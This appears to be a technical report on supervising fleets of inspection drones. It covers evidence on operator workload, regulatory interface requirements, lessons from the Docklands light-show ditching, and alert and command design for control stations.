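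Group commands can also replace one kind of work with another. In *UAV-SwarmAgent*, Sautenkov, Yaqoot and colleagues (2026) built a system in which an operator describes a search in one sentence and software plans the routes for up to five drones. In simulation, the system found the incident in 244 of 255 missions. But a mission typically sent back 37 camera frames for a person to check, which would take about three minutes at five seconds a frame. In the wildfire scenario, typically only 57 per cent of the frames showed the fire. The study had no human participants, so it did not test how well people would catch the errors.

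Automatic landing instead removes some of the supervisor's work. In a fleet of 20, at least seven quadcopters must land safely without help, leaving at most 13 for the supervisor. If nine in ten can do so, the simultaneous event no longer sets the limit, which becomes the queueing figure of 28. The company would have to show that nine in ten can still land safely in a storm, since the weather that triggers the landings may also make them fail.

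Adding a second person is enough only if that person is close by. Two people at the desk from the start could handle 26 aircraft in ten minutes. A colleague who takes five minutes to arrive has time for only six, which brings the total to 19 with the supervisor's 13, one short of the 20 required. Pooling supervisors doesn't save time unless it adds people, because three supervisors with 60 aircraft still need 15 minutes.

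### One commander and a hundred robots

The calculations don't show how people behave when they supervise many aircraft, and until recently there was little evidence about this. ASSURE's *Establish Pilot Proficiency Requirements* (2022), an FAA-funded project at three US universities, reviewed about 100 publications. Their experiments used groups of two to twenty vehicles, mostly in simple simulations, and none was a field study of the kind of mission companies plan to fly.

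The largest field test came from OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studies its final exercise, held at a mock town in Fort Campbell in November 2021. One commander at a time directed drones and ground robots through a virtual-reality headset, with no direct view of them. On the main days, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

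The commanders loaded a plan that the team had prepared in advance, started its phases, and ordered tactics such as surveying a building, but did not steer the vehicles. Software could then choose suitable vehicles nearby. In an account from Oregon State University, Adams compares this to a quarterback choosing a play. Wearable sensors recorded heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, and an algorithm turned them into a workload estimate every five seconds. Only 3.2 per cent of the 12,181 usable estimates, or about half an hour in total, reached the overload level. Adams says in Mobility Engineering's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* that overload was frequent but lasted just a few minutes at a time.

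The paper answers its title's question with "Yes!", which seems fair for a trained expert with a good plan. But there were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system. Other people acted as safety spotters, changed batteries and relayed messages. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload from a model, although watching is a large part of the job. On the largest shift, with 200 real and simulated vehicles, the two commanders worked together.

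The exercise is better evidence for group commands than for a 1:100 ratio. Its vehicles shared tasks and the commander mostly dealt with groups, whereas the power company's quadcopters fly separate routes. Succeeding in a military exercise is also a lower standard than flying inspections for years without hurting anyone. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) reports software that coordinates simulated teams of 200 aircraft, so software probably isn't what limits the ratio. That result doesn't show how well a person could oversee such a team.

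### Why 76 delivery drones were easier than four firefighting aircraft

A study with Wing, the delivery company, is closer to the power company's plan. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (Adams, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) analysed six Wing pilots in the company's delivery simulator. In the first one-hour trial, each pilot supervised an average of 27 or 31 drones, depending on the group. In the second, the average was 76. The simulated area around Dallas measured 37 by 20 miles. During each trial, one crewed aircraft approached, then two more at about the same time, and finally the weather turned bad enough to stop operations.

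Workload averaged 28.5 and 29.4 in the two versions of the smaller trial and 29.2 in the larger one, and it never reached 60, the level that means overload. The pilots also rated their workload as low, and they answered more than 92 per cent of the questions about the situation correctly in every trial.

Eye tracking suggests why the number of drones mattered so little. In the larger trial, 54 per cent of the pilots' glances went to the display of crewed air traffic and 19 per cent to the display of Wing's drones. The drones made their own deliveries, so the pilots had little to do except decide whether to pause launches (the study left out the option to order an immediate landing). They were watching one piece of airspace, which is about the same job with 30 drones as with 76.

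The report overstates its results when it concludes that they "debunk the traditional theory" that more aircraft harm a pilot's performance. The sample was only six people, and every pilot did the larger trial second, after an hour of practice with the same kinds of events, which may have hidden an increase in workload. The study did find a small rise in workload with more drones while two crewed aircraft were nearby. It didn't test a problem that required a separate decision for each drone, the case that limits the power company to 13.

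The workload models had predicted something very different. ASSURE had found that standard software added the same workload for every extra aircraft, which is implausible when most of them need nothing. It replaced this with a logarithmic formula, which the Wing study also used:

workload = a × (1 + r × ln n)

Here *a* is the workload of one aircraft, *n* is the number of aircraft, and *r* sets how steeply workload grows. The value of *r* for the Wing study is 0.5, so twenty aircraft produce about 2.5 times the workload of one, and 76 produce about 3.2 times. The full model, which added the unexpected events, predicted average scores of 78 and 92, far into overload, but the measured scores were below 30.

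Adams and colleagues blame the modelling tool and the lack of good models for this kind of work. They are probably right, but the algorithm behind the OFFSET workload estimates was trained on figures from the same tool. A gap this wide is a reason to be careful with both the tool and the estimates. In *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations*, Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues (2025) modelled one pilot with a large delivery fleet. They found that the number of aircraft had a small effect on workload, while other visual and mental demands of the task accounted for the changes.

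Supervising four aircraft can be harder than supervising 76. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* (October 2025) describes a simulation in which certified pilots each supervised four large uncrewed aircraft fighting a wildfire. The pilots took spoken orders from an air boss, answered by radio, and had to keep their aircraft away from other traffic themselves. They managed four aircraft even in complex situations, but performed worse when they had to avoid intruding aircraft, especially when two arrived at once from distant places.

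The two studies differ much more in the pilots' work than in the ratio of pilots to aircraft. Wing's pilots could let the drones fly without intervening, while the firefighting pilots had to listen, speak and change flight paths at the same time. The company can test its own plan by listing everything the supervisor has to do by voice or by hand for a single aircraft when a helicopter appears. If the list is long, 20 aircraft are probably too many for one supervisor, regardless of the results in Dallas.

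The first phase of NASA's research on detect-and-avoid displays assumed that each pilot would control no more than one aircraft (Rorie, Monk and colleagues, 2018, *Multi-UAS HITL*). A display that meets the resulting requirements may therefore be unsuitable for someone supervising twenty. Researchers at NASA's Langley centre later flew five drones at once with one supervisor for each, then ran simulations in which each supervisor had several aircraft. According to Aerospace America, the operators consistently told the researchers that they could not monitor multiple vehicles at once and would need automation to do more of the routine work.

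Other NASA work deals with m:N arrangements. *A Remote, Human-in-the-Loop Evaluation of a Multiple-Drone Delivery Operation* tests whether automation can keep workload manageable when several operators run a delivery fleet together. In *Operator Workload and Task Allocation in m:N Operational Architectures*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked 10 people with drone expertise how they would prefer to divide tasks in a simulated delivery service, and examined the role of workload, trust and self-confidence. These factors matter at a shared desk because a supervisor who trusts the automation too much, or is too sure of coping alone, may not hand over an aircraft in time. The company can't take a number for N from this study, though, because people's preferences for sharing work don't establish a safe ratio.

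ASSURE's own models support the same conclusion about staffing. Its researchers ran thousands of simulated shifts with up to 100 delivery drones. Workload rose with the number of aircraft in the air and the number launched together, though many of the effects were too small to matter in practice. The procedure for handling unexpected events affected workload more. Workload rose least, or fell, when the supervisor passed the affected aircraft to a second supervisor who dealt only with such events.

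Adding that second person makes sense for the power company, but the models can't show that one specialist is enough. They had no human participants, because the project dropped its planned human trials in favour of more modelling. They also left out simultaneous and cascading events. If a storm leaves twenty aircraft needing the specialist at once, they will queue for the specialist instead of the supervisor.

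### Too little to do

Overload is one problem. Another is that people are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens, which is the job they have when automation works well. Psychologists call the ability to stay alert in these conditions vigilance.

Industry experts told ASSURE that a delivery drone would have an unexpected event about once a week and would usually handle it without help. At that rate, twenty quadcopters flying four hours a day, five days a week, would produce 20 events in 20 hours, or one an hour. If each event took 45 seconds, the supervisor would be busy for 1.25 per cent of the time. The running example assumes 40 times as many events because it includes routine decisions as well as faults. The rate for a real service could be anywhere between the two.

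In the Wing study, the text of the weather report changed about 52 minutes into each trial to conditions that required the pilot to pause operations. In the trials with fewer drones, four of the six pilots had not reacted correctly after more than two minutes, and three still had not after more than five. Their workload was in the normal range at the time, so checking for overload would not have revealed the problem.

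Boredom may not have been the only cause. The new weather appeared as a line of coded text on a slide, and the pilots had never done the exercise before. They did better in the second trial, which had more drones, and Adams and colleagues attributed the improvement to learning. A loud alarm might have solved the problem. But the researchers had told most of the pilots roughly when to expect the update. Real supervisors usually get no such warning, and their shifts are much longer than an hour.

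There is little other evidence. ASSURE found no studies of vigilance and boredom in multi-drone delivery and listed this as a gap. It simulated a supervisor whose mind wandered for up to two minutes, and the effect on workload was smaller than expected. That result is not very reassuring, because the researchers chose how much each lapse would lower workload and slow scanning.

Adding aircraft to keep the supervisor busy would be a poor remedy. At one event per aircraft per week, the company would need 320 quadcopters to raise utilisation to 20 per cent, and a storm would then leave hundreds of them waiting for one person. A better remedy would be to give the supervisor useful work that can stop at any moment, such as reviewing insulator photographs, and to keep desk shifts short. ASSURE also suggests a "Watch Supervisor", who looks out for inattention among the people at the screens. This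 is realistic in a large control room but expensive for a company with one desk.

### A fixed ratio or a measured one

A legal limit, such as Canada's five aircraft per pilot, is easy to enforce. It also protects supervisors from employers who want them to take on a few more aircraft, and it doesn't depend on tests that the company designs and pays for. Because the evidence is so limited, a regulator could reasonably prefer a low limit even if the exact number is arbitrary.

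In the experiments, a limit of five would have allowed the firefighting flights, even though supervising four aircraft was already a strain, and forbidden the delivery flights, in which supervising 76 apparently caused no strain. A fixed limit also gives the company less reason to make its aircraft safer, because it would need just as many staff however well the quadcopters landed by themselves.

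An alternative is to tie the ratio to measured workload, which is feasible in a trial but harder in live operations. In an article about its wearable sensors, Oregon State University describes using them in the field with emergency responders as something for "one day". Even a perfect sensor would report an overload only after it had begun, and the company couldn't bring twenty aircraft down immediately. If half-hour flights had started at even intervals, stopping new launches would take about ten minutes to reduce the number in the air from twenty to 13. If all twenty had taken off together, it would take until the end of the flight.

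The queue of waiting aircraft is a simpler live measure. The control software already tracks how many aircraft are waiting and for how long. The company could hold launches whenever two are waiting and call a second person when any has waited two minutes. Supervisors would not have to wear anything, and the rule would respond directly to the delay that puts an aircraft at risk. It would miss problems that nobody had noticed, including the weather report in the Wing study.

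A regulator should care more about whether the supervisor notices a problem and acts in time than about workload. The pilots who overlooked the weather would have passed any workload test. The number of aircraft per supervisor should therefore depend mainly on response times and mistakes in trials that include a long quiet spell and an emergency affecting the whole fleet. Workload readings are still useful for showing how close a successful supervisor came to failing.

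The best rule is probably a low fixed limit for operators without evidence and a higher one for those that can show their supervisors cope with more aircraft. The higher limit should apply only under the conditions in which the operator showed this, because a new software version or a longer shift could make the evidence invalid. On the assumptions used here, the power company has a case for 13 quadcopters per person, provided each can land almost immediately. It could ask for 20 per person whenever a second trained person can reach the desk within four minutes, and 13 the rest of the time.

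## Designing the control station and its alerts

The supervisor of twenty distant quadcopters can act on a problem only if the control station makes it noticeable in time. European and British regulators require an interface that doesn't confuse the crew, but they specify almost nothing about screen layout or alert design, so the power company has to work out most of those details itself.

### What regulators ask of the interface

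OSO 20, the SORA objective for the interface, calls for a human factors evaluation, which is a check that people can use the equipment without making dangerous mistakes. EASA and the UK CAA's *OSO 20* set almost the same criteria:

| Robustness | SAIL | What the interface has to achieve | How to evaluate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | II and III | Present information and controls clearly and succinctly, without confusing the crew, tiring them unreasonably or contributing to dangerous errors | Inspection or analysis |
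| Medium | IV and V | The same | Demonstrations or simulations |
| High | VI | The same, and the evaluation must also cover workload in normal and emergency situations, the effectiveness and delays of emergency procedures, and the priority of alarms | As for medium, with closer official scrutiny |

The company's service is at SAIL III, so low robustness is enough. Medium robustness would provide better proof that the screen is clear, but it wouldn't require anyone to check whether the supervisor can cope in an emergency. Those checks are required only at high robustness, which is meant for far riskier flights. The company should still carry them out voluntarily in a simulator, because they are the checks that matter most when one person watches twenty aircraft.

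Neither text mentions the number of aircraft. EASA makes the drone's designer responsible for the evaluation, and the designer may have tested the screen with one aircraft in a quiet office. The CAA makes the applicant responsible, normally the operator, who knows the control room but can't easily change the software. Before buying, a European company should ask the designer how many aircraft were on the screen during the evaluation. EASA's *Medium robustness airworthiness requirements* encourages designers to use the principles in a proposed method for assessing interfaces at SAIL III. *New Publication* (2026), from the standards body EUROCAE, announces guidance on the SORA objectives that do not concern design. This guidance is more likely to help with crew procedures than with the screen.

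Both regulators also accept flying hours in place of the interface evaluation. At SAIL III, 3,000 test hours can satisfy OSO 20 at low robustness if they cover the full range of the intended operation and follow its procedures and training. For a 1:20 service, these hours are a poor substitute for the evaluation, because the fleet would reach 3,000 after only 150 hours of supervision, most of them probably uneventful.

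The proposed American Part 108 affects the interface mainly through simplified user interaction and the manufacturer's declared ratio.

### How a light show lost 427 drones

An accident in Melbourne shows that a screen can display the most important number and still be inadequate for the person watching it. On the evening of 14 July 2023, a crew launched 500 small drones for a light show over Victoria Harbour, in Docklands. Within a few minutes, 427 of them were in the water. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) gives a detailed account in *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025).

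The crew flew the show within sight, and the copilot's duties included watching the swarm by eye. The drones followed preset paths about 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding one another. An inspection fleet is quite different, but its supervisor would depend even more on the screen because the drones would be out of sight.

The pilot's laptop displayed a small box for each drone with an error, showing the drone's number, the error and the flight mode. Red boxes called for immediate action, orange ones meant the drone should return automatically, and blue ones needed only monitoring. The software displayed the highest wind speed any drone was encountering in the top right corner of the screen. The drones' limit was 8 metres per second, but the software gave no sound, flash or other alert when the wind exceeded it.

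Neither pilot knew the wind display existed. The manufacturer, Damoda, had added it in a new version of the software, and the operator had not formally trained its pilots on that version. They relied on a handheld meter at ground level. Thirteen minutes before launch it read 7 metres per second, and the pilot pointed out that the wind was probably stronger higher up. The copilot, who was also the operator's chief remote pilot, thought conditions were good enough. The operator's wind plan included the option of sending up a single drone to test the wind, but the pilot in command did not know this, and the crew did not do it.

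The pilot had also spent 18 of the last 30 minutes moving the show's flight path to clear a boat's mast, an unfamiliar task that required a colleague's help by phone. The client was waiting for a decision, the new chief executive had come to watch, and the harbour was closed to boats for only 15 minutes. The ATSB found that this workload and pressure contributed to the decision to launch.

The displayed wind speed passed the limit within ten seconds of the first reading from the air. Fifteen seconds after takeoff, 45 drones had errors, and another 78 developed them over the next half-minute. Most were blue errors for drones that were out of position because their motors could not hold them against the wind. The swarm then moved out over the harbour as programmed, and the displayed wind speed rose to 18.5 metres per second, more than twice the limit. Drones dropped out of the upper layers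 and hit those below.

About half a minute into the move, the pilot ordered the swarm to hold its position without selecting any drones, so the command failed. A second attempt five seconds later reached every drone still connected, but the wind was too strong for them to hold position, and most gradually sank into the harbour. The laptop still showed the letter L, for loiter, beside most of them when it lost contact. It lost contact with almost 400 in one 20-second period.

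Meanwhile, up to ten drones reported autopilot failures, a red error that the pilot had never seen on more than one drone at a time. The emergency procedure was to bring back each affected drone individually. Divers later recovered 236 of the 427 drones.

The ATSB recommended that Damoda add an active alert for excessive wind, pointing out that crewed aircraft have stall warnings even though the pilot already has an airspeed indicator. Damoda had said such an alert was technically possible and under discussion, but had not committed to adding it. The ATSB also recommended that the operator make sure all its pilots understand software changes before flying with them. The operator has since introduced test flights to measure the wind, and its crew now decides at several points during the launch whether to continue.

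The ATSB didn't count the missing alert as a cause of the accident. The pilots had never noticed the wind display, so an alert would have had to explain the display as well as warn that the wind was too strong. A flashing "9.9" might have meant nothing to them, but they could have understood "Wind 9.9 m/s, limit 8" without training. The pilot told investigators that seeing the wind exceed the limit would probably have led to ending the show.

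### What to show for every aircraft

The power company could show every reading from all 20 quadcopters all the time. With eight readings for each, the screen would hold 160 numbers, and a supervisor who spent half a second on each number would need 80 seconds to read them all. Or the company could show an aircraft's details only when the software detects a problem. That keeps the screen uncluttered, but the supervisor will miss any problem the software has no rule for.

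A reasonable compromise is to always show each aircraft's number, its position, what it is doing, whether that matches its instructions, and how old the information is. The age of the information matters because a quadcopter flying at 20 metres per second travels 100 metres in five seconds. Camera pictures, motor temperatures and battery voltages can stay hidden until the supervisor asks for them or an alert makes them relevant.

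The control station needs to measure what an aircraft is doing separately from what it has been told to do. At Docklands, the laptop displayed the commanded mode, so a drone sinking towards the water looked the same in that column as one hovering safely. The station could compare each drone's speed and height with its order and show "hold ordered, descending" for the sinking one.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang studied how much the screen should explain when drones change their behaviour by themselves (*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, 2021). Their system showed four search drones on a map beside live video. In an early version, when a drone changed its behaviour, a box opened showing the event that caused the change, the drone's response and its new flight settings. They showed recordings to 26 students from a course on drone software,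 and 83 per cent could not understand or check all the events that happened at once.

The researchers then shortened the messages and tested five recordings of about 90 seconds each. They analysed answers from 78 online workers with no drone expertise, who each watched one recording, and from seven people with drone experience, who watched all five. In two of the recordings, one drone reported mist while another reported a person. Among the online workers, 64 per cent understood both events when the screen showed only short labels beside the drones, compared with 48 per cent when it added detailed explanations.

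That difference is weak evidence by itself. About 16 online workers saw each recording, so the difference amounts to two or three people, and nobody had to control a drone. The other results strengthen the case for information overload. The most common complaint was that things happened too fast. Median workload was 66 and 72.5 in the recordings with one event, but 86 and 84.5 in the two with simultaneous reports of mist and a person. More than 80 per cent of the online workers checked the video or wanted to when there was one event, but only about 20 per cent reported viewing the video from both drones when there were two.

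People also believed false reports. In one recording, a drone mistook an object for a person and began to follow it, and five of the seven experts accepted the false identification. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations make this excessive trust worse, but their study can't establish that because it had no recordings without explanations for comparison. It does show that experience gives little protection against believing false reports.

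Their redesign gave a detailed explanation only when the software's confidence was low. This reduces clutter but could make such errors harder to catch, because the supervisor gets the least information when the software is wrong but reports high confidence. For the power company, a short label such as "possible crack, tower 14" should therefore always come with the photograph, whatever the software's confidence. The supervisor can check a photograph in a few seconds, but would learn little from a paragraph about why the software classified the insulator as cracked.

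Supervisors who are shown too much information will close alerts without opening the evidence, while those shown too little will open every aircraft's details in turn to reassure themselves. The company can spot both habits in the station's log within a few shifts.

### Ranking alerts and grouping them by cause

Damoda's colours ranked errors by what the pilot had to do. This is better than ranking them by how badly a component has failed, because a camera can fail completely without requiring urgent action. The ATSB found the software's alerts clear and easy to interpret for someone familiar with the system.

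The ranking failed because it treated each drone separately. One drone slightly out of position needs only monitoring, but at Docklands up to 397 drones reported that error simultaneously. Together, these reports were the clearest sign of the emergency, but the screen showed them as hundreds of low-priority boxes, too many to fit at once.

The power company's software should therefore count similar alerts as well as rank them. If three of the twenty quadcopters report position errors within ten seconds, the station could replace the three messages with one urgent alert reading "3 aircraft off course, wind near limit". The threshold of three is illustrative. A low threshold will sometimes group unrelated faults and waste a few seconds of the supervisor's time, but a high one could delay the only useful warning.

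To group alerts by cause, the software has to work out the cause, and it may get it wrong. A mobile network failure or a fault in the company's own server could make twenty aircraft disappear from the screen. It is safer to group alerts by what the supervisor can observe, such as "20 links lost", and to list possible causes underneath. The group must not hide exceptions. If nineteen quadcopters have lost their links and the twentieth has a failing motor, the motor alert needs its own line.

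The CAA's guidance for high robustness acknowledges that several failures may set off so many alarms that the pilot cannot find the right response. It suggests minimising or ignoring the less important ones, by design or by procedure. Design is preferable for a supervisor working alone, who would otherwise have to read the alarms to decide which to ignore. The software should keep a visible count of the alarms it has minimised and restore them once the emergency is over.

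An alert also has to attract attention. In the Wing study, most pilots were slow to react the first time a weather warning appeared as a changed line of coded text. In Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's study, a drone that needed manual control had a blinking icon and a changed status label, and six of the seven experts noticed the problem. The two studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but both support using a more noticeable signal than changed text for the few alerts that need a quick response.

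Urgent alerts have to be few, because false alarms add up across a fleet. Suppose each of 20 quadcopters produces one false urgent alert an hour and the fleet has one real emergency an hour. The supervisor would hear 21 alarms an hour, 20 of them false, and would soon learn to silence alarms before reading them. A designer who tests the software with one aircraft would hear one false alarm an hour and might think that acceptable.

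### Showing how long the supervisor has

The station should show how long the supervisor has to make each decision and sort the alerts by that time rather than by severity. A failing motor may be more serious than a weak battery, but if the quadcopter with the bad motor can fly for another five minutes and the supervisor has only one minute to choose a landing place for the other, the battery alert should come first.

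The countdown should end at the last moment when an order would still help, so it has to allow for the flight to the landing site and any delay on the command link. The screen should also show what will happen at zero, for example "lands at field B in 7:40".

The software can also work out whether the supervisor has time for everything on the list. If each decision takes 45 seconds and the supervisor takes the most urgent one first, all of them are possible only if:

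time left for the *k*th aircraft ≥ *k* × 45 seconds

Suppose four quadcopters need decisions:

| Aircraft | Time left | Decision finished after | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 60 seconds | 45 seconds | Yes |
| 12 | 100 seconds | 90 seconds | Yes |
| 3 | 120 seconds | 135 seconds | No |
| 18 | 300 seconds | 180 seconds | Yes |

The supervisor can't meet all four deadlines, although each looks manageable alone. The software could show this immediately, while there is still time to call a colleague or use a group command. If the supervisor began with aircraft 18 because its fault was the most serious, they would miss the deadline for aircraft 7 as well.

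Twenty countdowns running at once would distract supervisors, so only aircraft that need a decision should have one. Countdowns can also look more precise than they are, because a headwind may drain a battery faster than the software predicts. If supervisors see a countdown jump from four minutes to ninety seconds, they will reasonably stop relying on it. The company should therefore display a cautious estimate and check afterwards how often the real time was shorter.

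At Docklands, the wind exceeded the limit about half a minute before the swarm moved out over the water. Nothing on the screen drew the pilot's attention to this chance to stop.

### Selecting one aircraft

In most control software, the supervisor selects an aircraft and then chooses a command. This is quick, but the supervisor can forget which aircraft is selected. For example, after dealing with number 7, the supervisor may notice a problem with number 12, press "return to dock" and send number 7 home instead. Clearing the selection after every command prevents this mistake but makes it more likely that a command will go to no aircraft at all.

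Placing the buttons beside each aircraft's number avoids both problems for commands to a single aircraft. This takes up more screen space, so the buttons could appear only when the supervisor opens that aircraft's panel. The final button should include the number and the result, as in "Return 12 to dock 12". The Japanese advice to point at the aircraft and name it before giving a command would work well with this layout.

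Colour is a poor way to identify aircraft in a large fleet. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang gave each of their four drones its own colour on the map and in the side panel, and some participants still had trouble matching the drones between the two. Twenty colours would be much harder to tell apart, and if red is used for urgent alerts, it can't also be used to identify an aircraft.

Lists that re-sort automatically can also cause wrong commands. If a new alert moves drone 12 down a line just as the supervisor clicks, the command may go to drone 3. The list should stay still while the pointer is over it, and new alerts should appear beside it.

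The company should require confirmation only for actions that can't be reversed, such as stopping the motors, and make other commands easy to cancel. If "Are you sure?" appears before every command, people learn to click through it. Even at its lowest level, the UK CAA's *OSO 19* requires systems that detect or recover from human error to follow industry best practice. The company can use its logs to check whether the design works. If supervisors often cancel a command within a few seconds and give the same one to a different aircraft, they are selecting the wrong aircraft.

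### Commands to the whole group

Hold, return and land can each be the wrong command for a swarm. At Docklands, holding position required more power than the motors could produce, and landing would have put the drones in the harbour. Returning the whole swarm would probably have caused collisions, according to the ATSB, because the drones would all have flown back to the same small area with no way to avoid one another.

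The power company's quadcopters are better suited to a group return, since each has its own dock and its own stretch of line. Holding is a good first command when the supervisor needs time to think, if the wind is moderate and the batteries are not low. Landing on the spot is the last resort, because a drone may be over a road or a pond.

Before the supervisor sends a group command, the station should show which aircraft can carry it out, for example "Return: 16 can reach their docks, 3 have too little battery, 1 has no link". The supervisor could then send the sixteen home and deal with the other four. This preview has to appear immediately, without an extra page to read, or supervisors will avoid the group command when they most need it.

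The hold command should work differently, because an unnecessary hold does little harm and a late one may do a lot. A permanent "Hold all" button that needs no selection would have given the Docklands pilot five more seconds. That would not have saved the drones in such a strong wind, but after a crane collision like the two in Arizona, a few seconds might protect the next aircraft.

After any group command, the station should count how many aircraft received it and how many are carrying it out. Damoda's software showed a pop-up if a command failed to reach some of the drones, and the pilot had to acknowledge it before doing anything else. The message about a failed command should be prominent, but it should not block the controls during an emergency.

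Supervisors benefit from being able to select only part of the fleet when a storm covers only part of the line. They could draw an area on the map, which is flexible but slow, or choose from fixed sections such as "north valley", which is quick but may not match the storm. Fixed sections are probably better for the first minute. If supervisors regularly include healthy aircraft because the sections are too large, the company should redraw them.

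### Handing an aircraft to a colleague

EASA defines a handover as passing command and control from one control unit to another. Two supervisors who share a control unit might therefore pass an aircraft between them without meeting that definition, although the risk of confusion is the same. The company should use one procedure for both cases. The UK CAA's *OSO 16*, on crew coordination, requires procedures that define the crew's roles, assign their tasks and include a communication plan. The software still has to show the current assignment.

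The safest normal way to hand over an aircraft is for the supervisor to offer it to a colleague and stay responsible for it until the colleague accepts. If nobody accepts within, say, 15 seconds, the station should alert the supervisor who made the offer. Pushing an aircraft onto a colleague's screen is fast, but the colleague may be looking elsewhere. Letting a colleague take an aircraft without an offer helps if the first supervisor is overwhelmed, but it could surprise someone who is halfway through giving an order. The station can still allow this in emergencies, with a clear message on both screens.

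The Docklands crew did something similar by voice. When one drone flew away from the swarm, the pilot confirmed that the copilot had control of it before telling the copilot to stop its motors. Without that check, the command might have gone to a different drone or to none.

The receiving supervisor also needs to know what has already happened. The problem, the last order and the time left are probably enough at first. Without them, the supervisor has to investigate from the beginning and may repeat an order that has already failed. Frequent questions such as "Did you send it home?" are a sign that the handover screen leaves out something important.

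### Requirements that a regulator could test

The following list synthesizes the evidence above and does not come from any existing rule. The time limits are starting points that a regulator would have to adjust after trials. Requirements 1 to 5 rest mainly on an accident, and requirement 6 on a small experiment. Requirements 7 and 8 have the least direct evidence.

| Requirement | Test | Evidence |
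|---|---|---|
| 1. An alert names every safety limit that an aircraft exceeds and gives the current value | Raise the simulated wind past the limit without warning; the supervisor states the problem within 10 seconds | The Docklands pilots did not know about the wind display, which had no alert |
| 2. Similar faults on several aircraft produce one urgent alert, and unrelated faults stay visible | Cut nineteen links and give the twentieth aircraft a motor fault; the supervisor identifies both problems | Up to 397 Docklands drones reported the same low-priority error; the CAA warns of distracting alarms |
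| 3. The screen shows what each aircraft is doing as well as what it was ordered to do | Order a hold that one aircraft cannot maintain; the supervisor finds it within 10 seconds | Sinking drones still appeared as loitering |
| 4. "Hold all" works with no aircraft selected, while commands to one aircraft name their target | Give a series of urgent commands under time pressure; none goes to the wrong aircraft | The first Docklands hold command failed because the pilot had selected no drones |
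| 5. A group command shows which aircraft cannot carry it out safely | Order a return when three batteries are too low; the supervisor makes other arrangements for those three | Holding failed at Docklands, and a group return would probably have caused collisions |
| 6. Reports from the aircraft are short and come with the picture or reading behind them | Present two reports at once, one of them false; the supervisor rejects the false one | Agrawal and Cleland-Huang found overload from detailed explanations and widespread trust in a false report |
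| 7. The station shows the time left for each decision and warns when one person cannot make them all | Create four overlapping deadlines; the supervisor calls for help or uses a group command before missing one | OSO 20 at high robustness covers delays in emergency procedures; the calculation above shows how deadlines can conflict |
| 8. Each aircraft always has one named supervisor, who changes only when a colleague accepts it or visibly takes it in an emergency | Offer an aircraft to a colleague who does not respond; the first supervisor notices and keeps control | OSO 16 requires assigned tasks; the Docklands pilot confirmed who had control before ordering the motors stopped |

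## Deciding what the aircraft must do without waiting for a person

A control station can show how long the supervisor has for each decision, but for some events that time is too short to be useful. The power company has to identify those events before the first flight and make the aircraft respond to them without waiting for a person. It can identify them by comparing the time available to respond with the time a person needs to notice the problem, decide what to do and send an order.

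### A helicopter three kilometres away

Suppose quadcopter 12 is hovering beside a pylon when its receiver picks up a helicopter 3 kilometres away, approaching at 60 metres per second. The helicopter will arrive in:

3,000 ÷ 60 = 50 seconds

The company wants the quadcopter near the ground before the helicopter comes within 600 metres, which takes away the last 10 of the 50 seconds between detection and the helicopter's arrival. Descending 60 metres at 4 metres per second takes another 15 seconds, so the order to descend must arrive within 25 seconds of detection.

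A supervisor with nothing else to do might need 5 seconds to notice the alert, 10 to understand it and 5 to send the order. With a one-second delay on the command link, that makes 21 seconds, which is just fast enough. But if the supervisor is halfway through a 45-second job, finding a landing place for quadcopter 7, finishing it takes about 22 more seconds. The order then reaches quadcopter 12 after 43 seconds, when the helicopter is 420 metres away. If the supervisor abandons quadcopter 7 immediately, and switching between aircraft takes 5 seconds, the order still arrives a second late and quadcopter 7 has nowhere to land.

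| Detection range | Time left to give the order | Free supervisor (21 seconds) | Busy supervisor (43 seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 km | 0 seconds | Too late | Too late |
| 3 km | 25 seconds | In time | Too late |
| 6 km | 75 seconds | In time | In time |

Even 6 kilometres is not enough to rely on the supervisor. At that distance, an alert can wait up to 54 seconds for the supervisor's attention. Under the earlier queueing assumptions for twenty aircraft, more than a quarter of alerts would wait longer than that if the supervisor handled them in order. The company should plan for the slowest response it can reasonably expect rather than the average one.

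The consequences of a mistake matter as well as the time available. An unnecessary descent wastes a minute of inspection, so the quadcopter can descend first and let the supervisor decide when it should resume. Stopping the motors over a road can't be undone, so the company should plan routes where this is very unlikely to be the only option.

NASA researchers applied the same reasoning to large cargo aircraft. *A Framework for Dynamic Architecture and Functional Allocations for Increasing Airspace Autonomy* (Sakakeeny, Idris and colleagues, 2022) splits the job of avoiding a collision into getting information, assessing it, planning a solution and acting. When each pilot has one aircraft, the framework assigns distant conflicts to air traffic control, closer ones to the pilot and imminent ones to the aircraft. When each pilot has several, the pilot takes the distant conflicts and software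 in the ground station takes the closer ones. If the command link fails, the aircraft has to handle them all.

This is a reasoned proposal that nobody has tested in flight, and it leaves open whether a pilot should stay responsible for what the aircraft does on its own. It also needs adjusting for the quadcopters, because no air traffic controller separates aircraft over the company's farmland and software in the control room can't help once the link is down. The logic for avoiding a helicopter should therefore run on the quadcopter itself.

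### Recording the division

Companies can write this division down using a method published by JARUS, the group of regulators behind the SORA. *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations* (Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues, 2023) defines levels of automation, a way to assess their effect on safety, and the roles of the manufacturer, operator, pilot, service providers and regulator at each level. The table uses the summary of the levels in EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation* and adds the helicopter as an example.

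| Level | What the person does | Keeping clear of the helicopter |
|---|---|---|
| 0, manual | Everything | Supervisor sees it on camera and steers away |
| 1, assisted | Acts on information from the machine | Screen shows the helicopter; supervisor orders a descent |
| 2, task reduction | Leads, and shares the work | Software proposes a descent; supervisor approves it |
| 3, supervised | Monitors continuously and can step in | Quadcopter descends while the supervisor watches |
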